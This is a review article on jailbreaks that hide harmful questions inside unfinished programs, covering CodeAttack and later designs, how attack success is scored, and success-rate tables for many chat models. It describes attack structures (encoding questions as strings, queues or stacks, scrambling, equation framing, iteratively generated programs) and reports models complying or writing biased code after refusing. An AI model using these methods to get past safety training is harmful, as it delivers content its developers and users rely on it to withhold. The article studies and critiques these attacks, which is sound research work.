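# Harmful questions hidden inside code-completion tasks

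## Refusals, code completion and how attacks are scored

A code-embedded request is a question in ordinary language placed inside a program, such as in a variable, list, comment or function name. Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude refuse many harmful questions when a user asks them plainly. Since 2024, several studies have found that these models often answer the same questions when a user puts them in an unfinished program and asks the model to complete it. These studies are part of the wider research on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce content it would refuse to provide if asked directly.

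### Where refusals come from

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of documents, which for most current models includes a lot of program code. After this stage, called pretraining, the model can continue almost any text, whether a recipe, a threat or a sorting algorithm, but nothing in pretraining has taught it to refuse.

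Models learn to refuse through safety training, which is fine-tuning after pretraining that uses examples or feedback to teach a model to refuse or to answer safely. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and the model is trained to produce answers more like the ones they prefer. Direct preference optimization uses the same kind of comparisons but doesn't need a separate reward model. A third variant uses comparisons made by another model instead of by people.

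This works fairly well for plain questions. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested five commercial models of that year on 388 undisguised harmful instructions. GPT-4 complied with 8 percent of them and GPT-3.5 with 1.8 percent, while two Claude models and Google's PaLM-2 complied with none.

The problem is that the standard safety training methods mostly teach safe natural-language answers to natural-language prompts, while pretraining covers code extensively, as *CodeAttack* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) observed. A model can therefore read and write Python fluently but have seen very few examples of refusals in Python. The paper's evidence is the published accounts of training up to early 2024, and developers may have changed the mix since.

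### What finishing a program asks of a model

Code completion is the task of continuing or filling in an unfinished program. The classic version comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI fine-tuned on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub. The paper's test set has 164 hand-written problems. The model receives the first line of a function, with its name and inputs, and a short description of what the function should do. It writes the rest, and automatic tests check whether the code works. The 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8 percent of the problems with one attempt each. The model would otherwise go on to write extra functions, so Chen and colleagues cut off its output at the first sign of a new one.

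This tendency to continue the prompt matters for refusals. Chen and colleagues thought it more accurate to describe Codex as "trying" to continue the prompt than as "trying" to help the user (the scare quotes are theirs). To test this, they put three solved problems before a new one. Codex wrote worse code when the solutions contained subtle bugs than when they were correct. The gap was wider in larger models, and an explicit instruction to write correct code narrowed it only slightly. Codex was purely a completion model, whereas a present-day chat model has also had safety training, and a request to finish a program draws on both that training and the model's pretraining on code.

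A user can ask a harmless question, such as how to bake bread, in a few lines of Python containing two lists. The first list holds the words of the question, one per entry. The second is empty, and its name suggests that it should contain steps. The user asks a chat model to complete the program. A competent model fills the second list with short strings about mixing flour, water, salt and yeast, kneading the dough, letting it rise and baking it in a hot oven. The result is a recipe in English, with quotation marks and commas around the sentences, which the user can read without running the program.

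If the bread were replaced with a question that the model would normally refuse, the prompt would have roughly the shape of the attack that Ren and colleagues named CodeAttack. The model's output is ordinary prose inside a program, so a tool that inspects code for dangerous operations will find nothing to flag. Malicious software is a separate problem with its own literature. Chen and colleagues found that Codex was poor at writing complete malicious programs but could write parts of them.

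### Two ways for safety training to fail

Most writers on the subject explain such failures with two ideas from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). The paper examines what in the training of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 makes jailbreaks possible.

Wei and colleagues' first explanation is competing objectives, meaning that a model's training to do the task as asked outweighs its training to refuse. Developers train a chat model to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can set the first two against the third. Suppose a user asks a harmful question and also tells the model to begin its reply with a particular phrase of cheerful agreement. Training penalizes models for refusing innocuous instructions like the one about the opening, so the model writes the phrase. A refusal is then unlikely, because refusals seldom follow enthusiastic agreement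 in the pretraining text. When Wei and colleagues replaced the phrase with "Hello!", GPT-4 no longer gave the harmful answers, so the attack evidently needed an opening that a refusal could not naturally follow.

The second is mismatched generalization, where a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not cover. The example in *Jailbroken* is Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits that most people can't read. GPT-4 could follow instructions written this way, presumably because pretraining had exposed it to plenty of Base64, but it answered encoded questions that it would have refused in English. Encoding the question mattered more than asking for an encoded answer, and doing both worked best by far. Wei and colleagues also mention requests for answers in unusual output formats such as JSON, which programs use to exchange data, and this is about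 the closest their paper comes to giving the model an empty list to fill in.

The program with two lists could be a case of either mismatched generalization or competing objectives. A question broken into list entries looks little like a turn in a conversation, so safety training may not cover it. But the empty list also sets a task, and a refusal leaves that task undone. If the problem is coverage, safety training that includes code should help. Competing objectives are harder to fix, because Wei and colleagues argue that the fault lies in what the training optimizes and that larger models will still have it. They also expect mismatched generalization to get worse with scale unless safety training broadens along with the model's abilities.

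Attacks that Wei and colleagues built on the two ideas succeeded on over 96 percent of the prompts they evaluated, including all 32 in a set drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. These results support the ideas less strongly than they seem to, because an attack can work for a reason other than the one that inspired it. Comparisons like the "Hello!" test, which change one element and keep the rest the same, are stronger evidence. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two ideas a "prominent hypothesis" and says the reasons for these failures are not well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) nevertheless uses the same terms unchanged, and adds that safety training uses comparatively little data and so tends to overfit to the patterns in that data.

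### Counting successes

Nearly every study reports an attack success rate, the share of harmful test questions for which a judge rules the model's output harmful. Mazeika and colleagues define it for one harmful behaviour and a batch of prompts designed to elicit it. Extended to a whole set of N questions, with one prompt for each, the formula is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

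Here y_i is a harmful question, x_i is the prompt the attack makes from it, and f(x_i) is the model's output. The judge c returns 1 if the output gives a harmful answer to y_i and 0 if it does not. An attack that gets harmful answers to 416 out of 520 questions has a success rate of 80 percent.

The formula leaves open several choices that affect the result considerably. One is the number of tries. Zou and colleagues attacked models by adding a computer-optimized string of characters to the end of a question. Against GPT-3.5, their best short string worked 47.4 percent of the time, but the rate rose to 86.6 percent when they counted an attack as successful if any of several strings worked. Another choice is how many tokens the model generates before the evaluation stops. Mazeika and colleagues found that this number can shift the rate by up to 30 percent under the scoring rules of earlier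 papers, and they fixed it at 512. Earlier papers had not standardized it, and they concluded that comparisons across those papers were close to meaningless.

Studies in this area often take their questions from two test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench. AdvBench, by Zou and colleagues, is a collection of harmful instructions on themes such as misinformation, discrimination, cybercrime and dangerous or illegal advice. Zou and colleagues report 500 instructions, but Ren and colleagues count 520 in the set they used, and 520 is the usual figure. HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues, has 510 behaviours, of which 110 come with an image and the other 400 are suitable for models that only read text.

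Of those 400 behaviours, 200 are short, self-contained requests like those in AdvBench, 100 ask for copyrighted text, and 100 come with a passage of background that makes the request too specific for a search engine to be of much use. Mazeika and colleagues wrote the behaviours by hand, guided by a summary of the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI. The same percentage means different things on HarmBench and AdvBench, because a quarter of HarmBench's text questions concern song lyrics, book passages and similar material, where the harm is quite different from that of instructions for a crime.

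The judge is the model or person that decides whether an output counts as harmful. Early studies often just searched for stock phrases, which is unreliable because a model can apologize in its first sentence and comply in its second. Mazeika and colleagues tested candidate judges on such outputs, on random harmless paragraphs, and on harmful text that answered a different question. Many of the judges used in earlier work failed. Ren and colleagues used GPT-4 as their judge. HarmBench has its own classifier, trained to approximate human judgments, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) reports that it agrees with those judgments about as well as GPT-4 does. Judges still make mistakes, and two judges can produce different rates of harmful outputs from the same data.

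Even a correct score may show less than a reader would assume. Zou and colleagues require only a reasonable attempt at the harmful behaviour. Wei and colleagues sort outputs into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases. They do not grade the answers for accuracy, though they note that the answers often looked informative. A high attack success rate means that the model often failed to refuse, but most of these studies do not measure whether the text would have helped anyone do harm.

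### Precursors, 2021 to 2023

Code models have been known to produce harmful prose since Codex. Chen and colleagues reported that users could prompt it into writing racist and denigrating text as code comments, the notes that programmers leave for human readers. They had considered whether training on code would reduce this, since comments on GitHub are drier than the internet at large, but in their tests it did not help much. When prompted about particular genders, races and religions, Codex produced comments with biases similar to GPT-3's, though the comments were less varied. These were unfiltered research models, so users had no refusals to get around. But the result suggests that a model writing inside a program still draws on what it learned from ordinary text.

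ChatGPT refused some requests when it was released at the end of November 2022. On 4 December Steven Piantadosi, who heads a computation and language laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, posted a series of requests for short Python programs. The Intercept (2022) reported that one asked for a program to decide whether a person should be tortured, and ChatGPT wrote code that approved it for people from North Korea, Syria or Iran. Another asked for a program to decide who would make a good scientist, based on race and gender. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, an archive of AI failures, the code chose white or Asian men, but the New Statesman reported that it chose only white men. OpenAI later updated ChatGPT to decline that request.

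The Intercept's reporter then tried similar requests, such as for code to pick out air travellers who pose a security risk. ChatGPT sometimes refused sternly and, after repeated requests, wrote the program it had just called inappropriate. These are anecdotes about one early product, and they differ from the bread example because nobody hid a question. Piantadosi asked openly for the programs he got, and the prejudice was in their logic.

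Two months later, *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2023) described how to hide the question. It pointed out that models which follow instructions well have some of the abilities of a programming language, such as storing text under a name, joining two pieces of text, carrying out steps in order and choosing between steps on a condition. In a harmless demonstration, Kang and colleagues gave ChatGPT two named fragments, one asking for a Twitter thread and the other supplying the topic of inflation, and told it to join them and answer the result. ChatGPT wrote the thread. They took the idea of splitting a request from computer security, where attackers divide a malicious payload into parts that each look innocent.

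Kang and colleagues tested this on 25 scenarios covering hate speech, conspiracy theories, phishing, scams and fake product endorsements, against OpenAI's filters and ChatGPT's own tendency to give useless answers to malicious prompts. Splitting succeeded 92 percent of the time, but that is only eleven of twelve scenarios, because the other thirteen, including every scam, got through with no attack at all. After the researchers disclosed their prompts, OpenAI patched its defences against many of them, but modified versions still worked.

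In these experiments, only the question took the form of program data. The model answered in ordinary chat text and had no unfinished program to complete. Ren and colleagues put the answer inside the program as well.

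## CodeAttack: a question stored as data in an unfinished program

Ren and colleagues published CodeAttack in August 2024, in Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They chose code because models handle it well but safety training seldom covers it. Earlier attacks used Base64 or ciphers such as Morse code for the same reason. Ren's group doubted that these moved a question very far from the training data, because an encoded sentence keeps its meaning, and the encoded and plain versions may be more alike to a model than to a person.

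CodeAttack is a template consisting of an unfinished program with a gap for the question. The researchers wrote it once and then changed only the question. The versions in the paper just ask the model to complete the code. Unlike many jailbreaks of the time, they don't give the model a fictional role to play or tell it not to apologize.

### The three parts of the prompt

Suppose the question is again about bread: "Explain how to bake bread". Ren and colleagues use the term "input encoding" for the way the program stores this sentence. The simplest choice is a string, a piece of text between quotation marks, which keeps the sentence whole. Another is a queue, from which a program removes items in the order they were added. The program adds the words one at a time, each on its own line, so the sentence reads down the page. A third is a stack, from which a program removes the most recently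 added item first. To get the sentence back in the right order, the program has to add its words backwards, so a person reading from the top sees "bread" first and "Explain" last.

CodeAttack uses the term "task understanding" for a function that puts the sentence back together. The template gives the function a name and a purpose but leaves most of the work to the model. A string needs hardly any code, while a stack needs code that takes the words off one by one and joins them. Nothing runs this code while the model is writing its answer, so the model has to infer what the function would return to know what the rest of the program is about, and it can get this wrong. The function lets a model find the task under any of the encodings. It also makes the prompt look more like the programs in pretraining data, which should make the model more likely to complete it.

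The remaining part, the output specification, is an empty list that the model fills with its answer. According to a comment, the list should hold detailed steps for whatever task the function recovered. Ren's group saw this as the key to the design. The prompt looks like a request to initialize a variable, a routine programming task that safety training is unlikely to teach models to refuse.

### How the researchers tested it

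The study tested eight chat models from 2023 and early 2024. OpenAI's were GPT-3.5 and the June and November 2023 versions of GPT-4 (GPT-4-0613 and GPT-4-1106). Anthropic's were Claude 2 and the smaller Claude Instant, which the paper calls Claude-1. Meta's were Llama-2-7b, Llama-2-70b and CodeLlama-70b, where the numbers give the size in billions of parameters. The results describe that generation of models. *CodeMimicry* (Liang, Huang and Chen, 2026) tried CodeAttack on eight newer ones, and the attack's success rate averaged 28 percent.

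In the main experiment, Ren and colleagues gave each model all 520 AdvBench questions in Python programs, once with each encoding. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, to 0. At that setting the model always picks the most likely token, so repeating a prompt would have produced much the same answer.

The 520 questions provide less evidence than 520 distinct questions would, because the set is repetitive. Zou and colleagues wrote 50 instructions by hand and had an uncensored language model generate more, ten at a time, from five randomly chosen examples. Other researchers later selected 50 distinct questions, and many studies, including parts of this one, use only those.

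Before GPT-4 judged an answer, the researchers extracted the text from the answer list, so that the model was rating ordinary sentences instead of a program. When GPT-4-1106 rated its own answers to the stack version, it marked 72 percent as harmful in their original code and 86 percent after extraction. A study that gave the same judge the raw programs would probably have reported lower rates.

To check GPT-4's judgments, people rated three models' answers to the 50 distinct questions, counting an attack as successful if the answer directly did what the question asked. Their majority vote agreed with GPT-4 on 95 percent of the answers from GPT-4-1106, 96 percent from CodeLlama-70b and 98 percent from Claude-2. Errors of this size could explain a gap of a few points between two models, but not most of the differences below.

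The main results don't include questions asked in plain text. In a smaller experiment in the paper, GPT-4-1106 and Claude-2 gave no harmful answers to the 50 questions in plain text. For GPT-3.5, a reasonable guide is the 1.8 percent that Zou and colleagues measured on a similar set. The baseline rate for most of these models was therefore at or near zero.

### Success rates with each encoding

The attack success rates, in percent, were as follows.

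| Model | String | Queue | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 94 | 92 | 84 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 22 | 28 | 80 |
| GPT-4-1106 | 12 | 32 | 81 |
| Claude-1 | 89 | 87 | 84 |
| Claude-2 | 24 | 36 | 84 |
| Llama-2-7b | 33 | 88 | 54 |
| Llama-2-70b | 40 | 90 | 70 |
| CodeLlama-70b | 93 | 93 | 82 |
| Average | 51 | 68 | 78 |

According to the abstract, CodeAttack gets past the safeguards of all the models more than 80 percent of the time. No single encoding does that. The stack comes closest but reaches only 54 and 70 percent on the two Llama-2 models, and with the string, five of the eight models stay at 40 percent or below. With the best encoding for each model, the rate is above 80 percent for every model except GPT-4-0613, where it is exactly 80. The best encoding is the string for GPT-3.5 and Claude-1, the queue for the Llama-2 models, the stack for Claude-2 and both versions of GPT-4, and either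 the string or the queue for CodeLlama-70b. The study used one try per question, but finding the best encoding for a model took three runs through all the questions. An attacker who didn't already know which encoding to use would do worse than the abstract suggests.

The average rate rises from string to queue to stack, and Ren and colleagues concluded that safety training carries over less well the less an input resembles natural language. But the rate rises at each step on only three of the eight models, Claude-2 and both versions of GPT-4, where the step from queue to stack adds about 50 points. That step lowers the rate on the other five models, by between 3 points (Claude-1) and 34 points (Llama-2-7b). The average still rises because the three gains total more than the five losses.

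Ren's group attributed the losses to weaker models misreading the task. They observed that GPT-3.5, Claude-1 and the Llama-2 models had trouble with the stack and tended to mistake the first word of the question for the whole question. In the bread example, such a model would treat "Explain" as the task and fill the list with steps for explaining something. The judge would rate this output harmless, so the attack success rate would fall even though the model hadn't refused.

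If that is right, Llama-2-7b's 54 percent partly measures how well the model reads code, and the paper's description of such models as behaving slightly more safely with the stack is misleading. The explanation fits CodeLlama-70b less well. That model was built for programming, and the researchers do not list it among the models that struggled, yet its rate fell by 11 points, more than GPT-3.5's or Claude-1's.

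The encodings may also differ in more than their distance from natural language, which the researchers ranked by intuition and did not measure. A stack makes the question look stranger than a queue does, but it also makes the model write more code before the answer. Either difference could have caused the jump on GPT-4 and Claude-2.

In the string version of CodeAttack, the prompt contained the question as a complete English sentence between quotation marks. GPT-3.5, Claude-1 and CodeLlama-70b still gave harmful answers about nine times in ten, so putting the sentence inside a program was enough, without scattering or reversing its words. GPT-4 and Claude-2 usually didn't give harmful answers to a whole sentence in a program, and the attack's success against them depended mostly on how the question was encoded.

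### Comparison with other attacks of the time

Ren and colleagues compared these rates with those of five earlier attacks. They took most of the earlier figures from *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024), by Yi Zeng and colleagues, which used the 50 distinct AdvBench questions and combined the results of at least three tries. Ren and colleagues tested CodeAttack on 520 questions, with one try each. The extra tries favour the earlier attacks, so they can't explain why CodeAttack came out ahead.

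CodeAttack's lead over earlier attacks was largest on Anthropic's models. It worked on 89 percent of the questions against Claude-1 and 84 percent against Claude-2, while none of the earlier attacks worked on more than 4 percent against either model. Claude's robustness, which Zeng's group had suggested might come from Anthropic's use of AI feedback in training, did not extend to questions inside programs.

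The comparison leaves out the strongest attack in the source of those figures, one that Zeng's group designed themselves. It rewrites a question using persuasion techniques such as appeals to authority. It succeeded on 88 percent of the questions against GPT-4-0613, where CodeAttack's best rate was 80 percent. It was slightly behind CodeAttack on GPT-3.5, further behind on Llama-2-7b, and failed completely on both Claude models. CodeAttack worked on more models and needed far fewer prompts, since each of the persuasion attack's three tries could go through 40 techniques.

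### Replacing one part at a time

An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to find out what that part contributes. Ren and colleagues ran their ablation on the 50 distinct questions with four models, so each question accounts for 2 percentage points of a model's rate. The sample is small, but for the unaltered template it gave rates within 4 points of those from all 520 questions.

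Two of the experiments replaced a piece of code with an English comment. In one, a comment telling the model to put the words of the question together replaced the function. In the other, a comment asking for detailed steps replaced the empty list. Other experiments translated the whole program into two other programming languages. All rates here are percentages for questions stored as a string.

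| Version of the template | GPT-3.5 | Claude-1 | GPT-4-1106 | Claude-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, in Python | 90 | 92 | 12 | 24 |
| Comment instead of the function | 94 | 60 | 2 | 2 |
| Comment instead of the answer list | 82 | 42 | 6 | 10 |
| Translated into C++ | 90 | 92 | 16 | 72 |
| Translated into Go | 92 | 96 | 40 | 74 |

Removing the function lowered the rate on every model except GPT-3.5, where it rose by two questions. With a queue instead of a string, including the function raised the rate from 4 to 32 percent on GPT-4-1106 and from 74 to 86 percent on Claude-1, but only from 34 to 36 percent, or one question, on Claude-2. The function helped in most cases, but how much depended on both the model and the encoding.

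The researchers remarked on few plain refusals when they read the answers to the version with comments. Claude-1 tended to add ethical steps to its answer, while GPT-4 and Claude-2 were more likely to replace the question with a harmless one and answer that. One question was a request for a fake news article that could cause panic, and the model completed the program with a list of healthy eating habits instead. Such answers count as failed attacks, as do refusals and misreadings, so a success rate of 24 percent does not mean that the model refused the other 76 percent of the time.

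Replacing the answer list lowered the rate most on Claude-1, from 92 to 42 percent, and by only 8 points on GPT-3.5. Some of the drop may come from the scoring. The judge normally saw text taken from the list, and a prompt without a list may have produced answers that were harder to extract. GPT-4-1106 found less harm in raw code than in extracted text, so this extraction problem could have lowered the rates for this version, but it is unlikely to account for a drop of 50 points.

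In both experiments, the attack generally worked better when the prompt used code for something an English comment could have done. Ren and colleagues take this as more evidence that distance from natural language weakens refusals. The results fit their other idea, a learned bias towards completing code, equally well, because the function and the list also give the model more to finish. They tested that idea separately by placing a harmless sorting program in front of the prompt.

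The ablations also left out the stack, the most successful encoding, which brought rates on GPT-4 and Claude-2 close to or above 80 percent. They used a string or a queue, and with those encodings the rates never passed 36 percent on GPT-4-1106 or Claude-2 in Python. It is still unknown how much the function or the list contributes with a stack, where the words are in reverse order.

### Python and other programming languages

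Against Claude-2, the attack succeeded on 24 percent of the questions when the program was written in Python, 72 percent in C++ and 74 percent in Go. Ren and colleagues argued that the rates differed because safety behaviour carries over less well to languages that are rarer in training. Public collections of code contain much less Go than Python or C++.

Their Claude-2 results don't support this explanation very well. They count C++ as a popular language, yet switching from Python to C++ added 24 successful attacks across 50 questions, while switching from C++ to Go, the rarer language, added only one. The GPT-4-1106 results fit better, with success rates of 12 percent in Python, 16 in C++ and 40 in Go. The GPT-3.5 and Claude-1 results are little help either way, because their rates were already 90 percent or more in Python.

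GPT-4 translated the programs, and it may also have changed more than the language. The Go example in the paper contains code for running tasks in parallel, which the Python examples lack. A longer or more complicated program might have raised the rate in any language. The study used only one program per language, and a better test would compare several in each, all with the same structure.

Liang and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2026 with CodeMimicry, an attack in which a second model writes a new program for each question and revises it if the attempt fails. They tested four languages against Llama-3.3-70B, using 50 AdvBench questions with up to five tries each. The attack succeeded on 98 percent of the questions in Python, Julia and Java, and on 96 percent in Go. They took this as a sign that the weakness comes from code completion itself rather than from Python's syntax.

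That much seems fair, at least for this model, but the result doesn't tell us whether rare languages weaken refusals more than common ones. The four rates differ by one question. They are also so close to 100 percent that a real difference would have had no room to appear, especially with five tries. If each try succeeded independently with probability p, the rate after five would be

$$1-(1-p)^5$$

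This comes to 97 percent when p is 0.5 and over 99.9 percent when p is 0.9, so a language in which half the tries fail could look almost the same as one in which nearly all succeed.

The number of tries is more informative than the final success rate. Liang and colleagues report an average of 1.18 tries per question for Python, 1.44 for Julia and 1.58 for both Go and Java, counting a question that never succeeds as five tries. For Python, 50 questions at an average of 1.18 make 59 tries. The one failure counts as five, which leaves 54 tries for 49 successes, so at least 44 questions must have succeeded on the first try. The same arithmetic gives at most 42 first-try successes each for Go and Java.

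On Llama-3.3-70B, Python worked better at the first attempt than the two other languages, the reverse of what Ren and colleagues found on Claude-2. Liang's group attribute this to the large amount of Python in pretraining, whereas Ren and colleagues use the uneven mix of training code to explain why a rare language works better. Both effects could exist, since a model may have weaker safeguards in Go and also be worse at following a program written in it, and the balance could differ from model to model. Another possible explanation for the CodeMimicry result is that the model writing the attacks was better at Python.

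### CodeLlama-70b and Llama-2-70b

When the question was stored in a string, CodeAttack succeeded on 93 percent of the questions against CodeLlama-70b and 40 percent against Llama-2-70b. The models come from the same family, but CodeLlama-70b is better at programming. Ren and colleagues took the gap as a warning that training a model further for a particular domain can make it less safe in that domain.

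The gap depends heavily on the encoding. With a queue it shrinks to 3 points, because Llama-2-70b also answers 90 percent of the questions, and with a stack it is 12 points. Llama-2-70b has a fair chance of refusing or avoiding a harmful question when the program stores it as a whole sentence, while CodeLlama-70b does not. That advantage nearly disappears when the program splits the sentence into words.

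It is also doubtful that the extra code caused the gap. *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) makes clear that CodeLlama-70b was built from the Llama 2 base model, not from the Llama-2 chat model. Meta trained the base model on 2 trillion tokens, only about 80 billion of them code. To make the largest version of Code Llama, Meta trained this base model on another trillion tokens, about 85 percent of them code, then on more Python, and only then gave it instruction and safety training. Meta trained the chat model separately from the same base model, without the additional trillion tokens.

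The two models' safety training also differed. Llama 2's chat version went through several rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback. For Code Llama, Rozière and colleagues reused data from this training, a large set of conversations with examples of helpful and safe answers. They note that it contained few programming tasks, so they added about 14,000 programming problems with solutions that had passed automatic tests. These would teach a model to write working code but not to refuse anything. However, they also included some prompts about risks specific to code.

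They also found that longer fine-tuning on this data tended to make the model worse at programming, because the data prioritized safety. They looked for a point at which the model was still good at programming and, in their view, safe. So CodeLlama-70b may have had lighter safety training than Llama-2-70b, as well as training on much more code, and either difference could explain the 93 percent. Finding out which one does would require comparing two models with the same base and safety training but different amounts of code.

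The gap would have been hard to predict from Meta's own safety tests. The smaller Code Llama chat models produced almost no toxic text on a standard benchmark. Meta also asked 25 employees, including specialists in malware and computer security, to try to get harmful output from the models. They paid particular attention to requests for code with both innocent and malicious uses, rather than requests for dangerous prose inside a harmless program. For instance, a model refused to help write ransomware but supplied a script to encrypt every file in a user's home directory.

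*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reports that thirteen models built for programming refused nearly all harmful questions that called for an answer in prose. When the same models were asked for malicious programs on matching topics, their refusal rates were 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points lower. The benchmark is unpublished, and it did not place prose questions inside programs. But if these models are typical, a coding model that answers CodeAttack has not necessarily lost its refusals through training on code, since it may still refuse the same question in plain English.

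## Later designs and the success rates on newer models

CodeAttack is one of at least five published ways to hide a harmful question in a program that a model is asked to complete. The other four change the wording of the question, the order of its words, the task around it, or who writes the program. In 2026, one research group tested all five on the same eight models, and CodeAttack had the lowest average success rate.

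### What the other designs changed

*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* introduced ReNeLLM, the oldest of these designs, in November 2023, nine months before CodeAttack's publication. ReNeLLM has two steps. First, a language model rewords the question so that it keeps its meaning but other models are more likely to answer it. The reworded question then goes inside another task, which can be completing code, filling in a table or continuing a text. The process is automatic and uses language models to look for a combination of wording and task that works.

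In the ablation in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, harmful questions placed unchanged in a code-completion task succeeded 95.4 percent of the time on GPT-3.5 and 62.3 percent on Claude-1. Rewording alone did little, because the models still recognized the questions and refused them. The Llama-2 chat models mostly resisted code completion alone but complied more often when the researchers also reworded the questions. Ren and colleagues later found a similar pattern with whole sentences stored as strings. The two teams used different programs, so the pattern doesn't depend on one piece of code.

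In *CodeChameleon*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2024) scrambled the question before putting it in the program. They assumed that a model checks a user's intent before writing an answer, so they wanted a question that would pass the check but that the model could still understand. Their prompt contains the rearranged words and code that describes how to put them back in order, though nothing runs this code, as with CodeAttack. The rest of the program asks for a plan and a solution. Unlike CodeAttack's prompts, the prompt also has English wording that discourages refusals.

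*EquaCode* (Liang, Huang and Chen, 2025) adds mathematics to the code-completion task. It presents the question as an equation in words, where the unknown is the list of steps, and the model has to find the unknown by completing a program. The equation makes the prompt look like a problem to solve, and the program gives the model a place to put the solution.

Two of EquaCode's three designers later built CodeMimicry, which uses a new program for each question instead of a fixed one. Liang and colleagues had a second model, usually DeepSeek-R1, write an unfinished program, which they sent to the target model with a fixed request to complete the code. The wording of that request greatly affects the success rate. A judge then scored the answer from 1 to 10. If the score was too low, the second model used its earlier programs and their scores to write a new one, with up to five tries per question.

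This makes CodeMimicry harder to recognize from its code than the other designs, although a developer could still look for the fixed request. The attack also works with different writer models. Averaged over five target models, it succeeded on 96.8 percent of questions with DeepSeek-R1 as the writer, 93.6 percent with Grok-3 and 92.8 percent with DeepSeek-V3. The choice of writer mattered more on Claude Sonnet 4, where the three rates were 90, 82 and 78 percent.

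### Code-style and text-style instructions

Lv's group tested CodeChameleon on 820 questions, 520 from AdvBench and the rest from two smaller sets. GPT-4 judged the answers. The attack succeeded on 86.6 percent of the questions against GPT-4-1106 and 84.8 percent against GPT-3.5. On the Llama-2 chat models, the rate was 86.5 percent with 7 billion parameters, 76.2 percent with 13 billion and 74.5 percent with 70 billion. The rate was lowest on two versions of Vicuna, an open chat model, at 68.7 and 65.4 percent.

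The average success rate over the seven models is 77.5 percent, compared with 48.6 percent for the best of six earlier attacks. Unlike CodeAttack's main figure, this average doesn't seem to come from picking the best version for each model. The researchers wrote four scrambling methods, and in a smaller test the best one reached 85.5 percent on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, above the 76.2 percent in the main results.

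CodeChameleon did worse on Vicuna even though Vicuna had the weakest safeguards of the seven models. Three of the earlier attacks succeeded on Vicuna more than 90 percent of the time. Lv and colleagues think CodeChameleon did worse because Vicuna is worse at reading code. Ren's group gave the same explanation for weaker models' results with stacks. But coding ability doesn't explain the Llama-2 results, since the smallest and least capable of those models had the highest success rate.

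To measure the effect of the code format, the researchers rewrote the instructions as ordinary text and compared the two versions on the Llama-2 models. They tested each version with a plain question, a scrambled question, and a scrambled question plus a way to unscramble it. The code version had the higher success rate on every model in every condition, and the difference was largest on the two smaller models.

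Scrambling the question raised the success rate by 24 points in the text version and 63 points in the code version. Plain questions rarely worked in either version, so on these models the program helped mainly when the question was scrambled. Removing the unscrambling code lowered the success rates on the three models by 39, 47 and 30.5 points.

Some of the difference between text and code may arise because models are worse at unscrambling a question from a prose description than from code. When Lv and colleagues tested how well the Llama-2 models recovered the questions in the code prompts, the models reproduced the exact wording at most 14 percent of the time, but GPT judged the meaning to be the same in 86 to 97 percent of cases. So the models usually recovered the question's meaning from the code and still answered it.

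The researchers also tested their idea of a separate check on the user's intent. They left the questions unscrambled and wrote an agreeable opening to the reply for Llama-2 models to continue. The models gave harmful answers 88 to 99 percent of the time. Lv's group concluded that once a model gets past the check, it concentrates on answering. Competing objectives would explain the result equally well, since Wei and colleagues also used an agreeable opening as their example of that failure.

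EquaCode's ablation tests the equation and the code separately and together, using 50 AdvBench questions and six models. The average success rate was 17 percent for a plain English request for steps, 45 percent for the equation alone, 66 percent for the code alone, and 87 percent for both together. The paper describes the combined result as more than the sum of its parts, but 87 is less than the sum of 45 and 66, which is 111.

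A fairer comparison is with an attacker who tries the equation and the program separately and needs only one of them to work. If the two tries were independent, with success probabilities p and q, the combined rate would be

$$1-(1-p)(1-q)$$

Calculating this for each model and averaging the results gives about 76 percent. Combining the program and the equation did better, mostly because of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. On GPT-4o-mini, the program alone succeeded 26 percent of the time, the equation alone 16 percent, and the two together 74 percent.

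On all 520 AdvBench questions, EquaCode's success rate averaged 87 percent across ten models but was only 18 percent on Llama-3.1-405B.

### Five designs on eight models

Liang's group compared the designs on eight models from 2024 and 2025, using 50 AdvBench questions and, in a separate test, 70 HarmBench questions. The success rates below are in percent, and those for individual models come from the AdvBench test.

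| Model | ReNeLLM | CodeAttack | CodeChameleon | EquaCode | CodeMimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 36 | 94 | 82 | 90 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74 | 34 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5-chat | 4 | 6 | 94 | 84 | 96 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42 | 20 | 100 | 84 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 | 4 | 70 | 24 | 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38 | 20 | 98 | 94 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 44 | 62 | 48 | 70 | 96 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66 | 44 | 80 | 88 | 98 |
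| AdvBench average | 40 | 28 | 85 | 78 | 96 |
| HarmBench average | 23 | 20 | 71 | 57 | 96 |

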